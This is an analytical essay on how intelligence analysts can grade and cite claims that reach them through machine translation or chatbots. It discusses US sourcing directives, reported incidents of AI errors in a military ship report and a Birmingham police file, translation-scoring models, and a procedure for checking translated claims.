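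The mark might also end up repeating the grades beside it. US analysts are already advised to judge the probability of an event separately from their confidence in the judgement, but Kelly and colleagues cite research in which analysts and others treated the two as related. An analyst who trusts the sender near the port may well rate the translation highly too. This is less likely if the mark records a fact, such as whether a linguist has listened to the recording, rather than an opinion.

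Finally, the mark would have to change what people do with the item. For the four grades Kelly and colleagues examined (A1, A5, E1 and E5), analysts' rating of accuracy was the only rating that consistently predicted whether they would use the information. An analyst who reads "machine-translated" as a note on how the file was produced, and not as a reason to doubt that the convoy has left, would probably use the sentence just as before.

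## What the rules require, and two false reports that got through

Current rules rely more on describing sources than on grading them. American analysts must describe their sources in words, and since December 2024 a standard for open-source work has also required them to cite AI tools. Chatbot errors have still reached people who acted on them. In spring 2026, one nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. Another, about a football match that never took place, appeared in the police file used to support a ban on visiting fans in Birmingham in autumn 2025.

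### Describing a source in words

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the 18 US intelligence agencies, issues the American rules as numbered Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs). ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets nine tradecraft standards, and agencies must train their analysts in them every year.

Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources. The directive suggests considering factors such as accuracy, age, possible deception, the source's access and motives, and "technical elements of collection". An analyst could easily write two lines about the sender of the convoy message using these factors. It is less clear that the directive calls for a line about the translation program, because the program works on a message after someone has collected it. But the standard also covers "methodologies", so an analyst who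 wants to mention the program has good authority to do so.

Analysts must also keep the underlying information separate from their own assumptions and judgments. The convoy sentence does not fit clearly into either category. A linguist would have used judgment to decide between "left" and "may have left". The program produced "left", and the analyst receives that wording as something the sender said. An analyst can therefore follow the rule conscientiously, present "the convoy left the port" as information, and still mislead readers.

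ICD 203 sets fixed terms for uncertainty, each with a percentage range. "Likely" covers 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "roughly even chance" 45 to 55. In the invented convoy example, the probability that the convoy had departed was 80 per cent with the sender's report intact and 51 per cent after it had passed through three programs, so the wording should drop from the border of "very likely" to "roughly even chance". Analysts can use these terms to express the doubt a machine adds if they have some idea how large it is. They must also explain what causes the uncertainty, so the report could add that no linguist has heard the recording.

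A companion directive, ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers citations. Each endnote must name the originator and give a date and an identifier for finding the source. It usually also includes a source descriptor, which is a short account of the source's strengths or weaknesses. ODNI strongly encourages a summary statement about all the sources, including which ones corroborate or contradict one another. In the invented example of three reports on the convoy, an analyst writing such a statement would have had to address the harbour pilot's sighting of four ships still at their berths.

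An endnote should cite the most original source that presents the information in a form suitable for analysis. A foreign-language recording may be the most original source, but an analyst who doesn't know the language cannot use it, and so might reasonably cite the machine translation.

Source descriptors raise a similar problem. Analysts citing an intelligence report take the descriptor from that report and must disclose and explain any substantial change. This prevents careless rewriting, but it also means the descriptor will usually omit any doubt about a translation unless whoever wrote the original report mentioned it.

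The directive's record-keeping rule is less dated. If a source can change or disappear, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. One of the directive's examples is the transcript of a chat session. In 2015 ODNI presumably meant a conversation between people, but the rule suits a session with a chatbot equally well.

ICD 206 applies only to types of product that the agencies have put on a central list. In a crisis, when analysts are most likely to be in a hurry, an agency can send out a product without its sources and reissue it with them up to 30 days later. Agencies may also remove sourcing from less classified copies if they need to, so an ally who receives one of these copies might never see a note about a translation program.

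### Citing an AI tool

ODNI wrote a separate standard for open-source work, ICS 206-01, in 2017. The December 2024 revision, which ODNI (2025) announced on 26 March 2025, was the first version to cover AI.

Pangea Research, which explains intelligence standards to practitioners, reports that the standard defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. That includes a program that finds vehicles in satellite images and a language model that summarises reports. Translation software should count too, although analysts who have used it for years may not think of it as AI.

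The analyst must cite the tool in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed and how far to trust its output. Pangea Research explains this requirement in its own words, and its examples are more a guide to the standard than a checklist from it. For a generative tool, the relevant details are the model and version, the prompt, and any system-level instructions, meaning the operator's standing instructions to the model. For a program that identifies objects in images, they are the training data, the accuracy rate and the confidence threshold the analyst chose. An analyst who identifies someone by face recognition should record the system, its accuracy rate, the match score and the face database it searched.

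Pangea Research quotes the standard more directly on data that a company has resold or enriched. If the provider is not the original source, the citation should name the owner or creator of the original data, give the place where it is hosted, and list whatever anyone has added to it or altered. For example, if a company collects posts from several social networks, adds locations and mood scores, and sells the result as a single feed, an analyst who cites the feed should disclose this.

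This part of the standard comes closest to recording layers. If a commercial feed had supplied the convoy message in English, the citation should name the network and the person who posted it, and state that the provider translated it. But analysts can pass on only what the provider tells them, and a company selling a finished feed has little reason to describe every program behind it. Pangea Research accepts that the citation may have to leave out what the analyst does not know.

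Sourcing requirements depend on the product. A full assessment must cite its sources and describe the quality of each. A curated product, such as a daily media summary, must identify its sources but need not describe them in the same depth, and internal research files need only good metadata. This is a sensible use of analysts' time, but a daily summary is also an obvious task to give a language model. If the model drops a hedge, a later assessment may cite the summary's unhedged version.

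Applied to the convoy sentence, the three rules would produce something like this:

| Rule | What the analyst records | What the reader still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 | The sender's access, motives and possible bias, and the reasons for any uncertainty | Whether "left" was the sender's word or a program's |
| ICD 206 | An endnote leading to the message or its translation, with a date and a descriptor | Whether the sender hedged, if the endnote leads only to the translation |
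| ICS 206-01 | The programs, versions and prompts, who made the recording, and what changed on the way | How often those programs drop a "may" in that dialect |

Pangea Research compares an AI tool to a human source, treating the tool's training data as its access, its accuracy rate as its reliability, and its known failures as its limitations. The comparison usefully reminds analysts that a tool can be wrong, but its details don't fit well. A translator's access to the convoy message is the transcript it received, not its training data. A single accuracy rate, like a single reliability letter, also averages over easy and hard texts.

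Even a perfect citation would not show how reliable a translation is, because good and bad translations would both carry one, just as both would carry a label applied to all machine output. Someone still has to work out what the disclosed facts imply for each claim.

### Other rules and proposals

In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 on AI. The accompanying framework prohibited agencies from distributing reports or analysis based solely on AI output unless they gave readers enough warning to recognise this. The Trump administration has since revoked the memorandum, so the framework presumably no longer applies. ODNI has also done more general work on AI across the agencies, including a directive, ICD 505, and a framework that it was preparing in March 2026.

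The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied the problem in 2024 for the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which supports the government's central intelligence assessments. The institute concluded that AI was valuable to analysts but made familiar problems of bias and uncertainty worse. It recommended training for analysts and the officials who read their work, guidance on expressing the uncertainty that AI adds, and a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence analysis. It also favoured presenting technical information in layers, so that a minister could read just the main judgment and readers with more time could look at the model details.

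Accreditation would keep out untested tools. But a translator's quality depends on the language and the kind of text, so accreditation would have to be specific to both to solve that problem. With layered presentation, people in a hurry read only the top layer, so a warning that could change the decision has to appear there, next to the claim.

A 2024 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center argued for revising ICD 203 to take account of AI. The strongest reason in the directive itself is its distinction between information and judgment, because a machine's output often looks like information but contains choices that nobody has reviewed. The argument against revision is that "methodologies" already covers AI tools and that a new text would soon be out of date. A clause stating that machine-generated statements do not count as underlying information until someone has checked them against the source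 would avoid becoming outdated because it names no technology, but it would create a lot of work for anyone with 10,000 translated posts.

People who collect online material for courts keep stricter records. The Berkeley Protocol, which the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and the UN Human Rights Office published in 2020, sets standards for investigators of international crimes and human rights violations. Investigators should save a page's address and source code, a full capture of the page, any embedded files and their metadata, and a note of who collected it and when. They should compute a hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, so that a court can confirm it has the same file the investigator saved.

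Because a hash does not show that a post is true, the Protocol treats verification as a separate stage, in which investigators examine the source, the file and the content. Its guidance predates today's chatbots, but the method extends easily to a chain of programs. If the agency had saved the recording, transcript, translation and summary of the convoy message in this way, anyone who later doubted the sentence could have found the step at which "may have" disappeared, though the records would not have alerted the first reader to the omission.

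### A Chinese ship and its manifest

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with the episode. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of those two and a third person said that military aircraft were in the air. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes long extracts from CNN's article.

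According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the report began when an analyst at a special operations command queried a chatbot using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot reportedly drew on public information and classified intercepts, and it got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to write up the result in the usual format for an intelligence report.

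Each of these steps removed something a reader needed. An answer that blends an intercepted message with a web page has no single source to grade. Rewriting the answer as a report made it look like a report by someone who had examined the evidence. If the chatbot had expressed any doubt, the second use of AI could also have removed it, since models often make tentative statements firmer when they rewrite a text.

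Commanders treated the report as accurate. Shortly before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, learned that the analyst had used AI, and found that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that they called off the interception and the ship continued its commercial voyage.

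CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so it is hard to say what kind of mistake the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive calls it a hallucination. The chatbot may have invented the components, but it may also have misread a real entry on the manifest, or correctly read an entry for ordinary industrial equipment and drawn the wrong conclusion about its purpose. An agency could expose an invention by searching the manifest for the alleged cargo, but it would need an engineer to catch a wrong conclusion about real equipment.

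Schuler, Slashdot and The Maritime Executive all relay CNN's report, so their agreement does not corroborate it. CNN's four sources are better evidence, though they may partly be repeating the same internal account. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the regional command involved, responded to CNN's requests for comment. The outline of the story is probably right, but details such as how close the boarding came to happening are less certain.

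### Whether the rules would have stopped it

Separating information from judgment would have helped most. An analyst who followed ICD 203 would have reported what the manifest listed, then stated as a separate judgment that the goods were for a nuclear weapons program. A commander reading those two sentences could have asked who had made the judgment. ICD 203 also requires analysts to assess plausible alternatives, and most industrial goods that could serve a weapons program have ordinary uses too.

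The citation rule in ICD 206 might have caught the error even earlier. It required an endnote to cite the most original usable source, which here was the manifest or the intelligence about it, not the chatbot's answer. An analyst who opened that source to write the endnote might have seen that it did not support the claim. The officials who stopped the operation made much the same check when aircraft were already in the air.

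Citing the chatbot under ICS 206-01 would have given readers a reason to check sooner, but it is doubtful that the standard covered the report. It applies ICD 206 to public and commercial information, and the chatbot had mixed in classified intercepts. US Special Operations Command is also not one of the 18 intelligence agencies, though military analysts often work to similar standards. Even where ICD 206 applies, analysts can issue an urgent product before its citations, and late citations are little help when the decision to board a ship comes within hours or days.

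According to Schuler, CNN found that different military organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI generates. The Maritime Executive adds that CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before. If so, the ship case is known mainly because the planned response was so drastic.

IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reported on 22 September that three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had asked for investigations. They wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, asking them to give inspectors general unrestricted access. Their letter also cited reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, Iran. IANS noted that the material the senators released did not independently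 establish either failure.

The senators also criticised the revocation of National Security Memorandum 25. The framework issued with the memorandum would have required a warning on the ship report if the claim about the cargo rested solely on the chatbot. IANS does not date the revocation, so it is unclear whether the framework was still in force that spring.

Their letter said that strong standards should ensure that no disseminated intelligence product contains an AI-generated error. No standards can achieve that, and the old ones did not keep human errors out of the reports on uranium from Niger. It is more realistic to demand that nobody send armed personnel to a ship because of a claim that only a machine has made. No findings from the inspectors general had appeared in the news by early December 2026.

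### The match that never took place

Aston Villa were due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. In October the city's safety advisory group, which advises on large events, decided based on a police assessment that the Israeli club's supporters should not attend. The police file referred to a match in Britain between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham in November 2023, but the clubs had not played each other.

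The error came to light after people outside the force examined the file, and tracing its source took several weeks. Craig Guildford, the chief constable of West Midlands Police, gave evidence to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee twice. In December he attributed the mistake to the "scraping" of social media. In early January he told the MPs that the force did not use AI, and said an officer had searched a police system for football intelligence, found nothing relevant, and then looked up Maccabi's last match in Britain on Google.

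On 12 January 2026 Guildford wrote to the committee to correct this and apologise. The false match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and he said he had learned this only the previous Friday, while the force was preparing material for the police inspectorate. The chief inspector of constabulary, Sir Andy Cooke, reported his preliminary findings to the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, that week. Mahmood told Parliament that the match was an AI hallucination and that she no longer had confidence in Guildford, who retired within days.

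Explaining exactly how Copilot went wrong would require the officer's question and the full answer. West Ham played a European match in London on 9 November 2023, against the Greek club Olympiacos, so Copilot may have attached a real date and a real club to the name in the question. Asking when Maccabi last played in Britain suggests that they have played there, just as asking when the convoy left suggests that it has gone.

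The match was a minor part of the police case. The inspectorate found other inaccuracies in the file, including exaggerated or untrue claims about disorder when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in November 2024. The force had attributed some of these claims to conversations with Dutch police. The inspectorate also found confirmation bias, meaning that the force had looked for evidence to support a position it already favoured. A rule on AI would have removed the invented match but left most of these problems in place. Confirmation bias may also explain why nobody checked the match, since a previous visit by the club seemed to belong in such a file.

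British police already had a way to record how weak the item was. Under the 3x5x2 system, an officer who entered the Copilot answer as intelligence could have graded it no higher than 2 (untested source) and C (second-hand information without corroboration). That grade would have looked absurd beside a football result, which anyone can look up. But the grade works only if the officer grades the item and recognises that the assistant is not a first-hand source.

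The American citation rules would probably have caught this error more easily than the one about the ship. Copilot cannot be the most original source for a football result. An officer who had to cite a list of matches from West Ham or from UEFA, the European football association, would have found Olympiacos there instead. The check takes a minute and needs no expertise or classified access.

A duty to disclose AI tools would have been less dependable, because the people responsible for disclosing did not know AI had been used. Guildford said he and his assistant chief constable had both believed the result came from a Google search. Now that search engines give AI answers too, an officer can easily describe using an assistant as "googling". A form that requires the page a fact came from, with a saved copy attached, does not depend on the officer knowing the difference.

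A saved copy would also have prevented two wrong explanations to Parliament. If the force had kept a record of the Copilot session, as ICD 206 requires for sources that can change or disappear, Guildford could have checked it before his first appearance in December.

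## Three ways to grade a claim that a machine has passed on

A saved chatbot session helps whoever investigates a mistake afterwards, but a commander deciding whether to send an aircraft after the convoy needs to see the doubt beforehand, in the grade or beside it. An agency could treat the program as the source and use the letter to grade it, keep the sender's letter and downgrade the number, or leave the sender's grade alone and add a mark for the path the message took.

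The convoy message is a fair test of all three methods. The sender's record and the time of year support a grade of B2, but three programs have processed the message and no linguist has listened to the recording.

### Grading the tool

British doctrine already treats technical systems as sources, and Pangea Research compares an AI tool to a human source when it explains the American citation standard. Neither tells analysts to replace the sender's letter with the program's, but a two-character grade has room for only one letter, so an analyst who grades the program as the source has to leave out the sender's.

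If the agency has found its translator usually right on news articles but has never checked it on the sender's dialect, the correct letter is F, and the message becomes F2. This grade has one merit, which is that if the ships turn out to be at their berths, the error goes on the translator's record and the sender's next message keeps its B.

But readers can no longer tell how reliable the sender is. A worse sender might report 60 per cent of real departures and also report a departure 30 per cent of the time when the convoy is still in port. With the same three programs and the same starting belief of 20 per cent, both senders' messages get an F, although the good sender's message justifies a belief of 51 per cent and the poor sender's only 29 per cent.

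The agency would also have to build a track record for the program, and each record would hold only for one version, one language and one kind of text. If a linguist checked 100 translations from the dialect and found that 5 stated something the speaker did not say, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2 to 11 per cent. Covering ten languages and three kinds of text through two software updates a year would require 60 such tests, or 6,000 checked messages, each year, and each result would have a similar margin of error. A letter grade for a program seems more useful in a register that staff use to choose a translator for each language than on a single report.

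### Lowering the number

Keeping the source's B and lowering the information's 2 is closest to existing practice. The Ministry of Defence tells staff to evaluate whether a translation is trustworthy, and under the Admiralty Code they can record a bad result only in the number. British police do much the same with human go-betweens, keeping a reliable source's 1 but giving an uncorroborated second-hand item a C.

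It is hard to say how far to downgrade the credibility rating. The captains in Samet's study put A3 at 74 per cent and C3 at 60, so B3 presumably lies between them, and a belief of 51 per cent calls for something like B4. But NATO defines a 4 as an item that tends to conflict with earlier reports or known behaviour, and nothing conflicts with the convoy's departure. A reader who takes the 4 literally will look for a contradictory report that does not exist.

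The reader also cannot tell from a B4 whether the doubt lies in the speaker or in the translation. If the sender said "may have left", a better translation won't help, and the agency needs another observer. If the sender said flatly that the convoy had left, but in a dialect the program handles badly, a linguist could remove most of the doubt in five minutes.

Analysts can also count the same doubt twice. The three programs cut the message's likelihood ratio from 16 to 4.2. If one analyst lowers the ratio to account for this, and a second, who knows the text is a machine translation, discounts it again by the same factor, the ratio falls to about 1.1. The second analyst would then put the probability of the departure at about 21 per cent, almost the same as without the message.

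### Marking the path

*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), an essay in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, is the nearest published proposal for a separate mark. Pfaff, who teaches at the US National Intelligence University, wants agencies to require analysts to separate what AI contributed from what people did, and to describe the prompts. The American standard for open-source work already asks for some of this in citations. Neither the essay nor the standard puts anything beside the source grade, so the mark below is an illustration, not an agency's practice.

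This method records how many programs handled the claim and whether a person who knows the language has compared it with the original. The convoy message becomes "B2, three programs, unchecked". The B still describes the sender, and the 2 describes how likely the claim is if the sender made it. "Unchecked" means that nobody has confirmed that the sender made it.

| | Grade the tool | Lower the number | Mark the path |
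|---|---|---|---|
| Grade for the convoy message | F2 | B4 | B2, three programs, unchecked |
| Can a reader see the sender's good record? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can a reader see that the translation is in doubt? | Only by knowing that the letter is the program's | No | Yes |
| Whose record suffers if the ships are in port? | The program's | The sender's | Nobody's, until someone plays the recording |
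| Grade after a linguist confirms "left" | B2 | B2, if someone remembers why the number was low | B2, three programs, checked |

The mark has drawbacks. Software can count the programs automatically, but a person has to do the checking. A database with a two-character field would need a new field for the mark, and an ally's database without that field might drop it. Readers may also ignore the mark, as many people have ignored existing grades. A commander who sees "B2" and "the convoy left the port" may well read no further.

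Writing the warning into the sentence is safer: "According to an unchecked machine translation, the convoy has left the port." Anyone who copies the sentence then copies the warning too, though a summarising program could still remove it.

### The case for leaving the grades alone

Intelligence services have worked through human interpreters for generations without reporting a grade for the interpreter beside the agent's. They trained and tested their linguists, had colleagues revise important translations, and accepted that some mistakes would get through, even ones as serious as those over the Gulf of Tonkin. On well-edited text, a current program may translate better than a person. The subtitle of *REBEAL* (2026), a study of how researchers score translations, begins "Human References Are No Longer the Best Translation".

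The police scales could also be used without adding a new grade. An officer could treat the translation program as a person passing on information and grade the convoy message 1C, meaning a reliable source but second-hand, uncorroborated information. Once a linguist had heard the recording, the C would go back to an A. Officers already know these grades, whereas they would have to learn a new one.

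This argument is probably decisive for a German newspaper article but weaker for the voice message. The agency could settle the message's wording by playing a file it already holds, yet the message would get the same C as a dock worker's gossip, which the agency may have no means of checking. The comparison with interpreters also assumes that readers can safely ignore the interpreter's role, and American judges have had to decide when that is true.

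### When an interpreter's words count as the speaker's

Police officers often testify to what a defendant said through an interpreter. American hearsay rules keep out most statements made outside court, but they let prosecutors use a defendant's own words. The judge therefore has to decide whether the English words count as the defendant's or the interpreter's. They count as the defendant's if the interpreter was merely a "language conduit".

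This matters because a defendant has a constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them. In the leading case, *United States v. Nazemian* (1991), an undercover agent understood the defendant only through an interpreter, who did not testify. The District Court of the Virgin Islands' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* quotes the appeals court's reasoning that if the words were the defendant's own, she "cannot claim that she was denied the opportunity to confront herself". The appeals court told judges to weigh four factors case by case, and these apply fairly well to a translation program.

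| Factor in *Nazemian* | Applied to the convoy's translation program |
|---|---|
| Which party supplied the interpreter | The agency did, unless a platform or data seller had already translated the message |
| Any motive to mislead or distort | No motive, but a tendency towards expected wording |
| Qualifications and language skill | Test results for this version, this dialect and this kind of recording, of which there are none |
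| Whether later actions fit the translated words | Whether the sender's next messages, and the ships, are consistent with a departure |

In *United States v. Lucas-Hernandez*, decided by the same appeals court in May 2024, the witness was also the translator. Border Patrol agent Brian Mauler had taken a two-month Spanish course and admitted that he could not hold a conversation in Spanish. He had asked Lucas-Hernandez the same three questions he had used in several hundred inspections. The government argued that the four factors did not apply because there had been no interpreter. The judges replied that checking matters even more when nobody has tested or certified the person's language skills.

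The same reasoning applies to a website's translate button, which analysts may not think of as an intermediary. Mauler's three stock questions also suggest that an intermediary matters least when its task is routine. A program that has handled the same few phrases correctly hundreds of times is much closer to a conduit than one working with a new dialect.

The judges upheld the conviction anyway because they concluded that any error over the translation was harmless. The defendant's immigration file recorded about twelve deportations, and the agent had found him hiding in a remote sand wash near the border. An analyst can likewise leave a translation unchecked if other evidence already settles the question.

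In Minnesota, the trial judge in *State v. Lopez-Ramos* accepted an interpreter as a conduit although nobody had verified who or where the interpreter was. Prosecutors explained that the defendant had never formally challenged the translation's accuracy. The state's supreme court later held that the right to confront witnesses did not apply to the interpreter's translation. *Incompatible Approaches to Interpreters' Translations* (2021) criticises that decision and describes American courts as divided over *Nazemian*. The earlier *Confrontation and the Law of Evidence* (2014) complains that courts and prosecutors have used the conduit theory to get around a constitutional right.

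Analysts should worry about the Minnesota reasoning too. The sender of an intercepted message never sees the English version and cannot challenge it, so a lack of complaints is not evidence that the translation is accurate.

The test may not apply to software in American courts. An Irish court has ruled that evidence obtained through Google Translate is hearsay, but American law probably would not treat it that way because its hearsay rule covers statements by people, according to *Is Google Translate Inadmissible Hearsay?* (Sestile, 2025). A judge would have to examine the program's accuracy under some other rule, as the Kansas judge did when deciding whether a driver had consented to a search.

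### How human translators marked their doubts

A program can pass the conduit test on familiar material, but it differs from an interpreter in ways that the four factors do not cover. An interpreter can ask the speaker to repeat a word, and a good translator will mark a word they cannot make out. A program may do neither. One program may also translate every message an agency receives in a dialect, so its mistakes turn up in reports that seem independent. The company behind the program may also change it overnight.

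The US government's Foreign Broadcast Information Service (FBIS) used a system of marks for this. *Proliferation Issues* (1993), an FBIS collection of press and broadcast items on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, explains most of these marks on its last page, and the others appear in the items themselves.

| Mark | What it told the reader |
|---|---|
| [Text] or [Excerpts], at the start | Whether the item was the full text or only parts of it |
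| [passage omitted] | FBIS had left something out at this point |
| (?word) | The word was unclear in the original, and FBIS had supplied it from the context |
| A name in round brackets | FBIS had spelled an unfamiliar name by ear |
| [as received] | The oddity was in the original, as in "Vaal puts", a South African waste site |
| Other words in square brackets | FBIS had added them, as in "[Ukrainian] President Kravchuk" |

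Each item also opened with its origin, such as Tallinn Radio, in Estonian, at 17:00 GMT on 5 May 1993. FBIS told anyone who cited it to identify it clearly as a secondary source. This labeling was effectively a path mark, and American analysts read it for decades.

With these conventions, a translator who heard the hedge clearly but was unsure of the verb would have written "The convoy may have (?left) the port". The words "may have" show the sender's doubt and the brackets show the translator's, a distinction that is lost when the doubt is recorded only by lowering a number.

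BBC Monitoring, the British counterpart, inserted monitors' comments to identify speakers and point out unclear passages. In *Listening to the World*, from the Imperial War Museums, Suzanne Bardgett describes how closely the staff considered possible interpretations of individual words. *The Scope of FBIS* (2010), a study of both services' archives published in *Studies in Intelligence*, found a January 1998 report about rice prices that the BBC first issued as a 93-word transcript full of comments on unclear words. Nine days later the BBC reissued it as a 50-word paraphrase and removed the header "Text of Report", which marked a full transcript, so readers could see that they were no longer getting the speaker's exact words. *The Scope of FBIS* interprets this as a deliberate switch from literal translation to summary.

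The services were worse at marking corrections. FBIS once reissued a corrected item from Radio France Internationale under a new number, with a note at the top but no link between the two records in the database. Usually there was no note at all. Of nearly 4.7 million BBC reports in one commercial archive, almost a million were duplicates. Most were identical copies, but those from 1998 to early 2001 were retranslations with slightly different wording, which a computer search could easily count as separate reports. A path mark should therefore include an identifier for the original recording, so that two English versions of one message are not mistaken for two messages.

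The GDELT Project would like translation programs to produce two versions, one in smooth prose and one for professionals with alternative translations, connotations and confidence assessments. Developers could add such notes fairly easily, but an agency would still have to test whether they mark the right words as doubtful, because a speech recogniser that invents sentences during silence may not flag them.

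### Whether analysts need new methods

Other essays on AI in *Studies in Intelligence* stress different risks. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that the agencies could become obsolete unless they radically change their processes. Edmondson, an analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms that reward speed and easy reading gradually make restraint harder, and that the damage rarely appears as an immediate error.

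Edmondson's argument fits the convoy message better. "The convoy left the port" is very easy to read, and every check on it takes time. If the working environment pushes analysts towards the quick reading, a mark that depends on their goodwill will fail. Schlickenmaier's urgency is then a reason to have software record the message's path automatically, without slowing anyone down.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* goes further and proposes replacing the finished report with a searchable log of the analyst's work, including the source biases the analyst weighed, which published documents usually omit. The log would help an auditor, but a commander with ten minutes would not read it, so the claim would still need a line beside it describing the path it took.

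*AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin, treats intelligence as delegation. Decision-makers delegate the work of observing and interpreting the world to a service. On this view, a service that passes part of that work to a program is still responsible for the result, and decision-makers have good reason to want to know when this happens.

Pfaff is right that present methods do not explain how to validate a machine's judgment. He is less convincing when he lists translation among the tasks that suit AI and reserves his concern for AI as a "co-author" of reasoning. Choosing "left" over "may have left" in a translation is already a judgment, made before any analyst starts to reason. Describing the prompt would not reveal that judgment, because the prompt was probably just an instruction to translate. Pfaff's advice to use several models alongside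 human judgment is sound, although different models make many of the same mistakes.

### Programs that score translations

Linguists cannot read everything, so agencies may use another program to find bad translations. A quality estimation model predicts how good a translation is from the source text and the translation, without a human translation for comparison. Developers train the model to predict the ratings that people have given to translations.

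Some of these programs give each sentence a score, and others mark the words they find wrong. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's entries of both kinds for the 2025 WMT evaluation contest. MetricX-25 predicts the score that human raters would give. GemSpanEval marks each error with its type and severity, and repeats the surrounding words so that a reader can find it. MetricX-25 clearly beat its predecessor, and GemSpanEval was competitive with xCOMET, a strong earlier system.

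High scores mostly reflect whether a translation reads well and broadly keeps the meaning, but an extremely subtle error can still reverse that meaning. *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025), a collection of English–German examples for training error detectors, therefore rates how obvious each error is separately from how severe it is.

At the 2021 WMT contest, the best detector of critical errors in English–German translations scored 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. If 10 of 100 translations contained a critical error, a program that flagged 10 translations and was right about 6 of them would score 0.56. A linguist who read only the flagged translations would find 6 of the 10 errors. About 4 per cent of the unflagged translations would still contain a critical error, down from 10 per cent of all translations before the program ran.

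That contest is old, but recent papers report the same weakness. Oksanen cites a test designed to fool such programs, in which even a strong one failed to detect removed negations. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026), which uses language models to look for critical errors, says that quality scores are poor at detecting distortions of fact and still recommends human review of the output. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) notes that a translation can be fluent and close in wording to a correct one but still misstate a number, a name, the degree of certainty or who did something.

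*How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) tested the last of these. Each sample text was about a single entity, and the researchers counted how many entities the translation appeared to mention. Even translators with high quality scores often split that entity into several. An analyst reading such a translation could believe that two people had met when there was only one.

Names are the weakest point. *REBEAL* found that no scoring program detected a swapped name. The researchers also built a simple detector for name errors and gave it the source, the translation and the passage a person had already marked as wrong. The detector found all 21 name errors in English–Russian but none of the 55 in another language pair. They conclude that someone has to check names against the source, because a sentence with the wrong name still reads well.

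Human reference translations would help with scoring, but an analyst has none for a fresh intercept. The report on the 2025 WMT evaluation contest, cited in *Beyond Prompts* (2026), is subtitled "Linguistic diversity is challenging and references still help". An agency can sensibly use a low score to move an item up a linguist's queue, but it should not use a high score to remove an item if somebody is about to act on a name or a hedge such as "may" in the translation.

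### A checking procedure

The following steps apply to any claim that has come through a translator, and most of them also work for summaries and search answers.

1. Keep the original. Save the recording or page together with every machine version of it, the names and versions of the programs, and the date.
2. Find the sentence that carries the claim. A ten-minute recording may contain one sentence that would change what the reader does.
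3. Compare that sentence with the original on five points: negation, names, numbers (including dates and units), modality (words such as "may" or "must") and who is speaking or acting.
4. If the claim matters, look for support that shares neither the speaker nor the program.
5. Record the layers and exactly what somebody checked.

Analysts who do not know the language can do part of the comparison themselves. They can often recognise digits in a transcript, and they can search it for important names using a list in the original script. Checking negation and modality requires someone who knows the language. That person should first answer an open question, such as "What does the speaker say about the convoy?", because a question like "Did it leave?" suggests the answer.

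For the convoy message, the linguist plays a recording of perhaps 40 seconds and hears the particle that marks doubt. The report then reads "The convoy may have left the port", with the note "three programs; wording corrected from the recording". This check takes a few minutes and corrects the claim itself, which adjusting the grade could not do.

If no linguist is available, the analyst can run the recording through a second company's programs and move the message to the front of the queue if the results differ. Either way, the sentence should go out labeled "unchecked machine translation".

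### Choosing what to check

Five minutes for each of 10,000 posts comes to more than 800 hours. An agency therefore has to choose, and the best guide is what would happen if somebody acted on a mistake. The value of a check can be estimated as

harm avoided per minute = chance of a serious error × harm if someone acts on it ÷ minutes needed

The figures below are invented, with harm in arbitrary points, and assume that a linguist catches every error.

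| Item | Chance of a serious error | Harm if wrong | Minutes | Harm avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A post that names a man the police may arrest | 5% | 1,000 | 5 | 10 |
| The convoy message, with an aircraft waiting | 20% | 100 | 5 | 4 |
| A broadcast that repeats what a satellite image shows | 20% | 2 | 5 | 0.08 |
| A forum post for a monthly crime count | 10% | 1 | 2 | 0.05 |

Ranking by consequence puts the possible arrest first on the linguist's list, whereas a quality score alone would put it last because its translation is the least likely to be wrong. The harm figures are guesses, but the top two items would keep their order even if the figure for the arrest were twice what it should be. The broadcast ranks near the bottom because of the satellite image, just as the border agent's Spanish was harmless because of the twelve deportations.

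The same translation tool can be good enough for one item and not for another, so an agency should approve specific uses, not just tools. Similarly, the National Center for State Courts' *Machine Translation Guide* advises American courts to review regularly whether particular uses of machine translation remain appropriate.

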